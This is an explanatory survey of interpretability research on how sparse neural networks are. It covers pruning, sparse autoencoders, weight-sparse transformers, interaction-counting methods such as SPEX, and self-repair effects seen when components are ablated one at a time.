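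Turner and colleagues ranked all the weights by how much each one changes the model's output and removed those with the smallest effect, hoping to uncover a sparse model.

| Share of weights kept | Approximate number | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 nats |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 nats |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 nats |

Loss measures how badly a model predicts, and an increase of 0.01 nats lowers the probability it gives the correct next token by about 1% of its previous value. Removing 70% of the connections therefore barely worsens predictions, but what remains is still about 34 times the size of the original model. Predictions became much worse when only 1% was left, which is roughly the original size. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, nearly half helped on average, so a better ranking is unlikely to solve the problem.

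By a looser standard, fewer weights matter. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights, or about eight million, account for 90% of the total helpful effect, though removing many weights at once may do more damage than adding up their separate effects suggests. They suspect that a different choice of components would give a sparser description. This is some of the most direct evidence so far on how sparse the connections between features are in a network trained in the ordinary way. The connections are quite sparse, but there are still far too many for anyone to read the whole network.

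### Whether sparse autoencoders look for the right sparsity

Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo superposition by representing each feature as a separate component. If a layer has 1,000 dimensions, an autoencoder might describe it with 16,000 features, of which 50 are active on a typical input. That input is then described by 50 active features instead of 1,000 dimensions, although the total number of components is 16 times larger.

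Interpretability researchers have argued on an online forum about whether this is the sparsity that understanding requires. One critic gives the example of a network that draws animals. Its first half summarises a request in 50 variables, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its second half draws whatever these variables describe. An autoencoder trained on the second half might list "giraffe", "elephant" and a thousand other animals as its features, since only one of them is active at a time. But the second half contains no concept of a giraffe. With suitable values for the 50 variables, it would draw a unicorn, even if no unicorn had appeared in training. A list of known animals wouldn't explain how it does this.

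In this example, activation sparsity makes the explanation worse. The 50 variables are all active on every input and form the same 1,225 pairs each time. With one animal feature active at a time, no pairs are active, but the interactions between size and furriness are spread across a thousand separate entries. Temperature and volume are similarly useful for describing a gas because both always apply and can take any combination of values.

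Defenders of autoencoders reply that a language model does many different tasks, but only a few of them on any one input. A variable for the height of an animal and a variable for the grammatical mood of a Latin sentence are rarely useful on the same input. Even if each task uses a dense set of variables, those variables are inactive most of the time. Because the autoencoder has a limited number of features to cover all the tasks, it may do better to use 50 for animals than 1,000.

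One participant reported an experiment on a small language model with randomised weights. Autoencoders trained on it found mostly features with no obvious pattern, plus some that stood for single tokens, while those trained on the real model found much better features. So autoencoders pick up something the network has learned, and don't just reflect patterns in the text. This doesn't answer the critic's main objection, because a network could learn about furriness and tail length and an autoencoder could still have a feature for giraffes. The defenders' reply is plausible for language models, but it depends on how densely the variables within each task combine, and neither side measured that.

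An autoencoder's sparse features can't show by themselves that a network is sparse, because training the autoencoder forces most of them to be inactive. Similar pressures can distort explanations. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model whose mechanism is known to have several steps. A cross-layer transcoder, the tool behind the attribution graphs described earlier, could rewrite that mechanism as a sum of one-step mechanisms with the same outputs.

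Some evidence of sparsity comes from a network's original neurons, so it doesn't depend on training a tool to make the components sparse. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that language models' ordinary neurons are as sparse a set of components as the features of sparse autoencoders, and they use those neurons to trace circuits.

### Training a network with few connections

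Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead built connection sparsity into the network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually lowered the number of weights they kept, until about one in a thousand remained in their sparsest models. They also allowed only a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero.

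The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other node was fixed at its average activation. A node is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or one coordinate of what a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The same circuit has to work for every prompt in the task, unlike an attribution graph, which explains one prompt.

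The circuits in sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. At the opening quotation mark, an early layer produces two signals. The detector signal is positive for both kinds of mark, while the type signal is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the detector signal to find the opening mark and copies the type signal from there to the end of the string.

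The two signals interact because the head multiplies the type signal by the attention that the detector signal attracts. The circuit is still easy to understand because connection sparsity keeps it to nine connections, which are few enough to follow one by one.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a high average indicates a nested list. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute the average, and expected the model to close a nested list with only one bracket. The full model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. The result is good evidence for the explanation, which correctly predicted behaviour on inputs the researchers hadn't used to find the circuit.

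Circuits also have connections that their tasks don't use, which can make them harder to find. The main components of the string circuit have 41 connections, including the nine that the task uses, so it might be possible to find the circuit without knowing the task beforehand. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and components left out of the researchers' simplified description add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think this circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task. For manual study, they chose circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day of work.

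For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes predictions worse and circuits smaller. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same makes predictions better and circuits smaller. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They don't expect the method to produce or fully explain the most capable models.

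Because training imposed the sparsity, these results show that a network can perform simple tasks with few connections, but not that ordinary networks do. Gao and colleagues tried to relate sparse networks to ordinary ones by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with maps that translate activations between them. When they changed the "quote type" signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other quotation mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. The dense model therefore seems to contain something that corresponds to the signal, but it could still spread the computation over many more connections.

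In these models, the fewer weights the researchers kept, the sparser the activations in the residual stream became, although the researchers hadn't imposed sparsity on the stream directly.

### Are the sparse circuits real?

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models' circuits had fewer nodes than the dense model's on two of three tasks, and the third gave a mixed result. Drori then used the same search on a nonsense task, where the correct next word is "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, while a circuit for the corresponding real task, choosing "she" or "he", needed about ten. Finding a small circuit that performs well is therefore weak evidence that the model itself uses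 that circuit.

A further test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. In the examples used for the search, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the gender opposite to the second name's. Many of the circuits did this and failed when both names had the same gender, although the full model was right on 81% of such sentences. Drori attributes these failures to the search method rather than the sparse training. He also replaced deleted activations with zero instead of their average, which made the circuits smaller but, he suspects, less faithful.

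Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to explain one weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. They set a weight to zero, recorded where in a body of text the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. In new text, the places that fit the rule had to account for at least three quarters of the weight's effect.

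| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, especially in the comparison between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture. But at least 85% of the remaining weights have no reliable rule of this kind. Most of them may need a longer description, or one that involves other weights.

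Removing connections after training seems to help less. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) deleted 70% or 90% of the weights in an image-recognition transformer, then trained it further to recover some of the lost accuracy. The network became more modular, meaning that its neurons split more cleanly into groups with weak links between them. Zhang then looked for the circuit, or set of nodes, behind the decision about each of 100 classes, such as "American alligator". The circuits had about a third as many weights at 70% sparsity and a ninth as many at 90%. But they had slightly more nodes than the circuits in the original model, which took up 15% of all nodes, and circuits for different classes overlapped at least as much as before.

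Zhang's circuits had fewer weights only because the deletion had removed weights everywhere, and a reader would still have as many nodes to interpret. Some of the sixteenfold reduction that Gao and colleagues found may have the same cause, since they counted connections rather than nodes. Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on two tasks, so this is probably not the whole explanation. A network trained to work with few connections may also organise its computation differently from one whose connections are removed after training.

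### Few neurons matter for one image

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) also found a kind of sparsity in an ordinary image classifier, ResNet-50. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, they measured how much each channel contributes to the score of the network's predicted class. A channel is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. Its contribution depends on both how active it is and how strongly the score responds to it, so a very active channel can contribute nothing. Their method, CODEC, calculates these contributions with integrated gradients, a technique that gradually changes the activations from a baseline to their actual values and adds up the effects on the score.

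Melander and colleagues measured the sparsity of channels' contributions over 50,000 images, on a scale from 0, where all channels contribute equally, to 1, where only one contributes. If ten out of 100 channels contributed equally and the rest not at all, the value would be 0.76. Contributions were sparser than activations in every layer they examined, and became sparser towards the output. The measurement doesn't force most contributions to be small, so this sparsity comes from the network.

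The contributions also became more varied from layer to layer. To describe how the average contributions differ between classes, the researchers needed more independent dimensions in later layers than in earlier ones, and more for contributions than for activations. Fewer channels matter for any one image, but different classes depend on different combinations of them. As with the 190 pairs, the difficulty is that the shorter explanations of individual decisions have less in common.

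In a second step, CODEC uses a sparse autoencoder to find groups of channels that contribute together. The analysis imposes sparsity at this step, but the groups are still useful. Switching off the 2% of channels most important to the groups for "black widow" greatly reduced the network's accuracy on black widows and hardly affected other classes.

Sparse contributions don't imply sparse interactions. For a = b = 1 and a baseline of 0, integrated gradients assigns contributions of 0.5 to a and 0.5 to b in both the product a × b and the average (a + b)/2. Both functions output 1, but the interaction between a and b is 1 in the product and 0 in the average. Telling the functions apart requires changing the two components separately and together.

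## How many interactions do trained networks have?

Researchers who count a trained network's interactions usually count those between its inputs. A researcher hides some of the words in a text, runs the network on the rest, and records one number from the output, such as the score for "this review is positive". Each choice of words to hide is a mask, and a text of n words has 2^n masks. With the outputs for all the masks, the researcher can write the network's output exactly as a sum of 2^n terms, one for each subset of the words. The terms for subsets of two or more words are the interactions.

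### Two ways to write the same outputs

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the example of a review that contains "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose a network gives this sentence the following scores, where higher means more positive and the other words always stay visible:

| Visible words | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither "never" nor "fails" | 0 |
| "never" | −1 |
| "fails" | −2 |
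| Both | 5 |

Harsanyi terms, which the economist John Harsanyi introduced in game theory, build up the score from the masked text. If f(T) is the score when only the words in T are visible, the term for a set of words S is

I(S) = sum over all subsets T of S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × f(T)

where |S| is the number of words in S. This gives 0 for the empty set, −1 for "never", −2 for "fails" and 5 − (−1) − (−2) + 0 = 8 for the pair. The term for the pair is the interaction as defined at the beginning. A term counts only if all its words are visible, so researchers also call these AND terms. With both words visible, the terms add up to 0 − 1 − 2 + 8 = 5.

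Fourier terms use every mask for every subset:

F(S) = (1/2^n) × sum over all masks T of (−1)^(number of words in both S and T) × f(T)

An output gets a plus sign if an even number of the words in S are visible and a minus sign if the number is odd. Here the terms are 0.5 for the empty set (the average score), −1.5 for "never", −1 for "fails" and 2 for the pair. Each score is the sum of these terms, with the sign reversed for any term whose set contains an odd number of visible words. With only "never" visible, the score is 0.5 + 1.5 − 1 − 2 = −1.

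The Harsanyi term for "never" is its effect while "fails" is hidden. Its Fourier term, multiplied by −2, is its average effect over the cases where "fails" is hidden and where it is visible. Showing "never" changes the score by −1 in the first case and by +7 in the second, so the average is +3. The average effect of "fails" is +2. An additive explanation based on these averages would give both words positive effects. Kang and colleagues found the same result when they applied standard additive methods to this sentence.

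Errors in the outputs also affect the two kinds of terms differently. A Harsanyi term for ten words is calculated by adding and subtracting 1,024 outputs. If each output has a small independent error, the term's error is typically 32 times as large as the error in one output. A Fourier term is an average, so small errors stay small. Kang and colleagues chose Fourier terms for this reason, but the choice can greatly affect the number of large terms.

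### Finding the large terms

A text of 100 words has 75,287,520 subsets of five words, too many to test separately. Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX, finds interactions among this many words with far fewer runs of the network. It starts by running the network on the text with 256 related masks. From the outputs it calculates 256 numbers, each the sum of many Fourier terms. If only a few terms are large, most of these sums contain at most one large term.

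SPEX then has to find which words each large term includes. It repeats the runs with certain words switched from hidden to visible or from visible to hidden. Switching one word reverses the sign of every term that includes it. Testing 100 words one at a time would take 100 repetitions. SPEX needs only 40, because it switches the words in combinations taken from an error-correcting code, a technique used in digital communication to recover messages from noisy signals. With the original masks, that makes 41 sets of 256 runs. SPEX does this for three families of masks, so it needs 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 runs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) puts the number at about 20,000.

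SPEX relies on the sparsity it reports. If thousands of terms had similar sizes, each sum would mix many of them and SPEX could not separate them. Its code is also designed for terms with at most about five words. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when interactions aren't sparse, but such a failure would be noticeable because they test each explanation on 10,000 new random masks. They report R², which is 1 if the explanation predicts every output perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average. A high R² is therefore evidence that a few terms describe the network's behaviour on masked text.

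ProxySPEX needs only about a tenth as many runs. It runs the network on random masks and trains a substitute model to predict the outputs. The substitute is a sum of at least several hundred decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Because the substitute is made of decision trees, Butler and colleagues can calculate its Fourier terms exactly without running the network again, and they keep the largest.

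Using trees to find interactions works well if strong interactions build on smaller ones. A tree considers one word at a time, so it can easily find a strong three-word interaction if one of the words matters by itself and a second matters in combination with it. In a simulation with ten unrelated five-way interactions and no smaller ones, the trees did badly.

To test whether real interactions build up in this way, Butler and colleagues took 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. They removed one member at a time from each of the strongest terms and checked whether the smaller subset was also among the strongest. On average, over 80% were. This percentage makes the pattern look stronger than it is, because it includes terms for single words, whose only smaller subset is the empty set. In one of their illustrations, the strong terms are the empty set, word 1, word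 2, and the pair of words 1 and 3. This set of terms scores 87.5%, although the pair is its only interaction and word 3 is not a strong term by itself. A stricter measure, which requires every smaller subset to be strong, falls as more terms are counted. Both measures cover only the terms that SPEX found, which may not be all the terms in the network.

### How much a few terms explain

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on movie reviews of different lengths, using DistilBERT, a small language model trained to recognise positive and negative reviews:

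| Words in the review | Average number of terms found | R² with SPEX | R² of an additive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 32–63 | 150 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| 128–255 | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

The shortest reviews are the best test of sparsity, because for reviews of up to 14 words SPEX has more runs available than there are masks. In these reviews, it found that an average of 37% of all possible terms were nonzero, which is not sparse, although many of those terms may be tiny. For the longest reviews, it found fewer terms and its predictions were much worse. It seems unlikely that a review of 1,500 words has fewer interactions than one of 12 words. SPEX probably misses many small terms in long texts, which together account for a good part of the 29% of the variation that it doesn't explain.

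There is better evidence that interactions have a low order. Kang and colleagues also fitted models to short reviews that include every pair, or every pair and triple, without assuming that only a few of them matter. On reviews of 8 to 15 words, R² rose from 0.84 for an additive explanation to 0.96 with pairs and 0.99 with triples. On reviews of 32 to 63 words, pairs alone raised it from 0.68 to 0.90.

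Interactions matter more when a model has to combine facts. Kang and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose answers require information from several sentences. With 8 to 15 sentences, an additive explanation reached an R² of only 0.38. Adding pairs raised it to 0.63, adding triples to 0.77, and adding groups of four to 0.84. In an example with 128 sentences, the strongest triple that SPEX found was exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. There are 341,376 possible triples, so this can hardly be a coincidence. But on questions that require counting or arithmetic, explanations with only a few terms reached an R² of just 0.48 to 0.67 for the same model, leaving a third to a half of the variation unexplained.

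Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with additive explanations on four datasets. Including interactions improved R² by about 15 to 25% on average. They used DistilBERT for movie reviews, CLIP-ViT-B/32 (which matches images with captions) for pictures, and Llama models for the two question-answering datasets. They give the size of the Llama models as eight billion parameters in the main text but three billion in the appendix.

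On the movie reviews and the captioned pictures, about 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full substitute model. The reviews had 256 to 512 words, and the captioned pictures had 60 to 85 inputs, counting image patches and words. About 200 terms is a tiny fraction of the possible interactions, which number at least 2^256 for a review and 2^60 for a captioned picture. However, this doesn't show that the network has only 200 interactions, because the substitute is an imperfect copy of the network.

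### What random masks leave out

A random mask hides each word with probability one half. In a text of 300 words, about 95% of masks leave between 133 and 167 words visible. R² therefore measures how well an explanation predicts a network's response to texts with roughly half their words missing. The network may process these texts differently from ordinary ones.

Random masks also make high-order interactions hard to notice. Suppose ten words raise a score by 10, but only when all of them are visible. This happens in one mask out of 1,024, so it causes a variance of about 0.1. A single word that always raises the score by 1 causes a variance of 0.25. An explanation that includes only the single word would therefore have a higher R² than one that includes only the ten-word interaction, even though the interaction adds ten times as much to the complete text's score. So the finding that interactions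 have a low order applies to masked texts, and complete texts may contain higher-order ones.

Butler and colleagues also ran a test that stays closer to ordinary text. They used each explanation to choose a few words whose removal should change the output most, then removed them from the full text. The words ProxySPEX chose had over 20% more influence than those the additive method chose. This confirms that interactions also matter near the original text, but doesn't show how many there are.

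Each of these terms also applies to only one text. An interaction between the third and eighth words of one review can't be reused for the next review, which has different words in those places. If each of 1,000 reviews needs 200 terms, a complete record would contain up to 200,000 entries. The more often the same combinations recur, the shorter a general description could be.

### Interactions between attention heads

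Interactions between inputs differ from interactions between a network's internal parts. As the parity example showed, a few simple gates can make every group of inputs interact. Testing whether a network's components can be studied separately therefore requires switching off components instead of hiding words.

Butler and colleagues did this with attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each. They studied three groups of three neighbouring layers (96 heads per group), at the beginning, middle and end of the model. For each group, they chose 5,000 random subsets of heads to keep, set the outputs of the group's other heads to zero, and scaled up the remaining outputs to compensate. They then recorded the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history. Each run took 1.7 seconds, so each group took less than two and a half hours.

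They used ProxySPEX to predict which heads they could remove with the least damage to the model, and tested the pruned models on the other 111 questions. At every level of pruning they tried, these models were more accurate than models pruned with an additive explanation. They also did better than the best of 5,000 random selections. Heads therefore interact enough to affect which ones the model can do without.

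Butler and colleagues summed the squared Fourier terms to measure how much of the variation came from single heads and how much from interactions. The share from interactions was markedly larger in deeper layers, especially for heads in the same layer. If this holds more generally, analysing heads separately should work better in early layers than in late ones.

One school subject is limited evidence for this conclusion. Accuracy could change only in steps of 1/120. A typical run turned off about half of the heads in a group, so accuracy was measured on a badly damaged model. Because each experiment covered only one group of layers, it could not detect interactions between early and late heads. Butler and colleagues compare the total strength of interactions but don't report how many pairs or triples of heads interact strongly, so the study doesn't establish that interactions between heads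 are sparse.

### A proof with conditions

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University claims something stronger than a measurement. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove that a network has relatively few strong Harsanyi terms if it meets three conditions:

1. Interactions above some order M are exactly zero.
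2. On average, the network's confidence in the right answer rises as more of the input becomes visible.
3. Confidence doesn't fall too steeply when part of the input is hidden. With m′ of m variables visible, the average must be at least (m′/m)^p times its value with m visible, for some constant p.

When half of the input is hidden, the third condition lets average confidence fall by at most half if p is 1, but to about a thousandth of its value if p is 10, which makes the condition very weak. The proof gives a useful limit only when p is small. Ren and colleagues can't guarantee a small p in general, but in the language models they tested, p was about 0.9 to 1.5.

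The conditions limit how large the sum of all interactions of a given order can be. Suppose the three-way interactions add up to 60 and we count an interaction as strong if its size is at least 1. If all of them are positive, at most 60 can be strong. But if positive and negative interactions cancel so that their sum is only 1% of their total size, as many as 6,000 could be strong. Ren and colleagues include the degree of cancellation in their formula and discuss this case separately. Sparsity therefore also depends on limited cancellation, which isn't one of the three conditions.

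They compared the theorem with measurements on 1,000 sentences and three language models, OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B. To keep the calculation manageable, they treated only ten words in each sentence as variables, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 subsets. They counted a term as strong if it was at least 5% as large as the largest one.

| Model | Strong terms, on average | Average upper limit from the theorem |
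|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 29 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 51 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 30 | 184 |

Only about 3 to 5% of the terms are strong, which supports the claim for ten selected words. The count includes single words, and ten words have 55 subsets with one or two members, so an average of 30 to 50 strong terms is about as many as a list of every word and most of the pairs. The number of strong terms also varies widely between sentences. For OPT-1.3B, the standard deviation is 52, almost twice the average. Nobody can calculate all the Harsanyi terms for texts with hundreds of words, so for those texts the claim depends on the theorem and its conditions.

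Between 84.5% and 89.9% of the sentences met the second condition. The sentences that did not had more strong terms, 43 to 80 on average, but this is still a small fraction of 1,024. The condition seems to favour sparsity but not to be the only reason for it.

Ren and colleagues also list cases in which interactions are not sparse, such as random noise in the output, parity and periodic functions, and an OR over many inputs. For example, if a network recognises the sky when at least one of ten image patches is blue, its output expands into 1,023 Harsanyi terms of equal size. Ren and colleagues call such cases special and note that one can treat an OR as a single concept.

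Later work from the same group, *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024), splits a network's output into a part described by AND terms and a part described by OR terms. Many splits reproduce the output exactly, so one approach is to choose the split whose terms have the smallest total magnitude. This favours sparse explanations, so some of the sparsity comes from the method. The results are also unstable. When Chen and colleagues ran the search twice on the same sentence and the same BERT model from different starting points, the two lists of the 100 strongest interactions overlapped by only 21%. More than one short list of interactions can therefore reproduce a network's outputs, so it is risky to treat the entries in any one list as parts of the network's reasoning.

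Chen and colleagues respond by looking for interactions shared by several networks trained for the same task. Ren and colleagues had argued that interactions must also recur across different inputs, because otherwise a network would need an extremely large number of them. But this argument assumes that the number isn't that large, which is what we are trying to find out.

### Combinations across layers

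To study how components combine across layers, *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* introduces a method for measuring the contribution of every path that goes through one neuron in each layer. For a tiny change in the input, the effect along a path is the product of the slopes at each step. As in integrated gradients, the method adds up these products as it moves the input from a baseline to its actual value. By the chain rule, the contributions of all paths add up exactly to the change in the output. Adding up the contributions of the paths through a single neuron gives the same contribution for that neuron as CODEC.

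One test used a small network for recognising handwritten digits, with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 128 neurons, which gives about 1.6 billion paths to each output. Less than 0.1% of the paths account for half of the output, while accounting for the same share takes around 1% of the connections or nearly 10% of the neurons in a layer. By this measure, the network is sparser in paths than in neurons. But that could still mean up to 1.6 million paths, compared with about 13 neurons in a layer, so the list of neurons is far easier to read.

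The strongest paths turned out to be much easier to find than one would expect from the total number of paths. The search extends paths one neuron at a time and calculates an upper limit on how strong each unfinished path could become. It always extends the path with the highest limit, and it can stop once no unfinished path could be stronger than those already found. In a network with 12 hidden layers and about 1.5 × 10^28 paths, it found the strongest 100,000 in 11 minutes on a laptop. It isn't guaranteed to be this fast on every network. The search can't yet follow single neurons in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, because the slopes between just two layers would take up 2.5 terabytes.

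Like integrated gradients, the method divides the effect of a product between the inputs being multiplied, so it doesn't count interactions, despite the paper's title. In a network that computes a + b − ab, for example, it assigns half of the product to a path from a and half to a path from b.

The researchers also applied the method to attention heads in ViT-B/16, an image classifier. For one class and one pair of layers, they grouped the paths by whether they went through a head or bypassed the heads in the residual stream. Paths through a head in both layers contributed little overall, much as Elhage and colleagues had found in their two-layer language model. However, this small total was the sum of positive and negative contributions that partly cancelled, and the pattern changed from image to image.

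Cancellation was also common in the digit network. One neuron in the first hidden layer was active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for "3", because the strong positive and negative contributions along its 16,384 paths to that score nearly cancelled. For each neuron in that layer, the researchers divided the total size of its contributions by what was left after cancellation. This ratio was about three times as large for paths as for individual connections, and networks trained from other random starting points gave almost the same result. A neuron with a small net effect may therefore be part of many strong paths, which an explanation of the network would have to include.

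## What goes wrong when parts are tested one at a time?

Butler and colleagues switched off random groups of attention heads, but researchers more often ablate one component at a time, which means removing it and seeing how the output changes. They can remove a component by setting its activation to zero, to its average, or to the value it has on some other text. Testing 1,000 components this way takes only 1,000 ablations, but the results can be misleading if the components interact.

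### Two components and four measurements

Suppose a network outputs 1 if it behaves correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and its behaviour depends on two components, a and b.

| | Nothing removed | a removed | b removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If either component is enough to produce the behaviour, removing one changes nothing, so someone who tests them separately will think that neither matters, even though removing both destroys the behaviour. If both are necessary, removing either one lowers the output by 1. The separate effects add up to 2, but removing both also lowers the output by only 1.

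The size of this error is exactly the interaction. Adding the two separate effects and subtracting the joint effect gives

[f(a,b) − f(0,b)] + [f(a,b) − f(a,0)] − [f(a,b) − f(0,0)] = f(a,b) − f(a,0) − f(0,b) + f(0,0)

The right-hand side defines the interaction. It is 0 − 1 = −1 when either component is enough and 2 − 1 = 1 when both are necessary.

Testing pairs would reveal both cases, but if three components can replace each other, removing any two of them still changes nothing. Greedy search avoids discarding every substitute because it doesn't put back what it has removed. If it removes a first, the behaviour doesn't change, but it then has to keep b. If it had started with b, it would have kept a. Either result is sufficient for the behaviour, but neither shows that there was an alternative.

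Real components often fall between these extremes. In the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, the text "< u , v" is followed by a closing ">" with probability 0.547. Removing one piece of the weights lowers this to 0.158, removing another lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The separate drops of 39 and 30 percentage points add up to more than the joint drop of 50, as if both pieces were necessary. But the first removal divides the probability by 3.46 and the second by 2.25. If these effects multiplied, removing both would divide it by 7.8. It actually divides it by 11.9, as if the pieces were partial substitutes. The sign of an interaction can therefore depend on whether the change in probability is measured as a difference or a ratio.

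### Later components that compensate

Language models seem to contain substitutes. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", where the answer is "Anna". They identified heads, which they called name movers, that copy the right name to the output. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) recount in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that ablating these heads activated a backup head and weakened heads that normally work against the right name. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair.

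McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model during factual recall, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random components during training and would be an obvious cause of backups. Each ablation affected only a few later layers, so the compensation was not spread over the whole network.

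In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on the full range of text that models train on, and looked at the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect on the output was largest. They found self-repair in many later layers of several models, but it was imperfect and noisy, and its size varied from head to head. Part of the self-repair came from normalisation, the step in which the model divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head's output can make the stream smaller, so normalisation scales up whatever remains. Another part came from a small set of neurons that erase what earlier components wrote.

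When a later part of a network erases some of what an earlier part wrote, removing the earlier part can make the later one appear to repair the damage, even though it is doing nothing new. Suppose a head adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron subtracts a third of whatever the head wrote. Together they contribute 3 − 1 = 2. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the score falls by 2, although the head wrote 3. The neuron's own contribution rises from −1 to 0, and someone who noticed only this rise might think the neuron was compensating for the loss.

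Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general works like this. They call the later component a counterweight because it opposes the earlier one even before anyone removes anything. To test this, they asked four language models, each with roughly seven to nine billion parameters, to say whether statements were true. The statements came in pairs, one true and one false, that differed in a single detail. In every model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the total effect on the answer.

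They then changed the core neurons' activations in steps instead of deleting the neurons. They call each setting a dose, where 1 is the normal activation, −1 is the activation on the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. If a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 4 on the false one, doses of 1, 0 and −1 give activations of 6, 5 and 4. An ordinary ablation, which sets the activation to zero, is then a dose of −5, far outside the normal range. For a pair with activations of 4 and 0, the same ablation is a dose of only −1. An ordinary ablation can therefore disturb the network much more on one text than on another.

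A backup that switches on after a loss would do nothing until the dose fell below some level. The contribution of a counterweight should instead follow a straight line:

contribution = own part + γ × dose

The slope γ is negative for a counterweight and positive for a component that passes on the core's signal. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". The slope differed reliably from zero for 68 of them, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten name-copying and related heads that the method could reach followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights.

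If this is right, self-repair is easier to handle than it seemed. A counterweight still interacts with the core, because its contribution depends on the dose, but one slope describes that dependence over the normal range. Researchers would still need a slope for every pair of components that matters. In models with two core neurons, applying a low dose to both moved some later components more than the two separate effects combined, so slopes for single neurons are not always enough.

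The evidence covers one task and one word of the answer, and the researchers chose the later components because they were connected to that answer. Rushing and Nanda's noisy results came from a much wider range of text. It is therefore too early to conclude that all self-repair has the same explanation.

### Requiring every combination to work

Bushnaq and colleagues take a different approach. They look for parts that researchers can remove in any combination, as long as the input doesn't need them. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix W as a sum of C simple pieces:

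W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ

Each piece is a rank-one matrix, so it reads the activations along a single direction V and writes along a single direction U. If V = (1, 1) and U = (2, 0), a piece that receives the activations (3, 1) reads 3 + 1 = 4 and writes 4 × (2, 0) = (8, 0). If it receives (1, −1), it reads 0 and writes nothing, so removing it makes no difference on that input. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, so the method can separate computations that share dimensions because of superposition. Training keeps any difference between the matrix and the sum of its pieces small, and treats that difference as an extra piece that is always unnecessary.

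A separate network estimates how necessary each piece is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its stated dimensions imply more than 500 million parameters, about eight times as many as the language model it helps to explain. Training adjusts this network and the pieces together, so that the pieces add up to the original weights and as few of them as possible are necessary on each input.

Training also favours simple pieces, because the penalty on a piece rises more than proportionally with the number of tokens at which it is necessary. A piece that is fully necessary at eight tokens has a penalty of 8 × log₂(9), or about 25, while two pieces that are each fully necessary at four tokens have a total penalty of 2 × 4 × log₂(5), or about 19. The penalty therefore favours putting two unrelated computations in separate pieces, even when they would fit into one.

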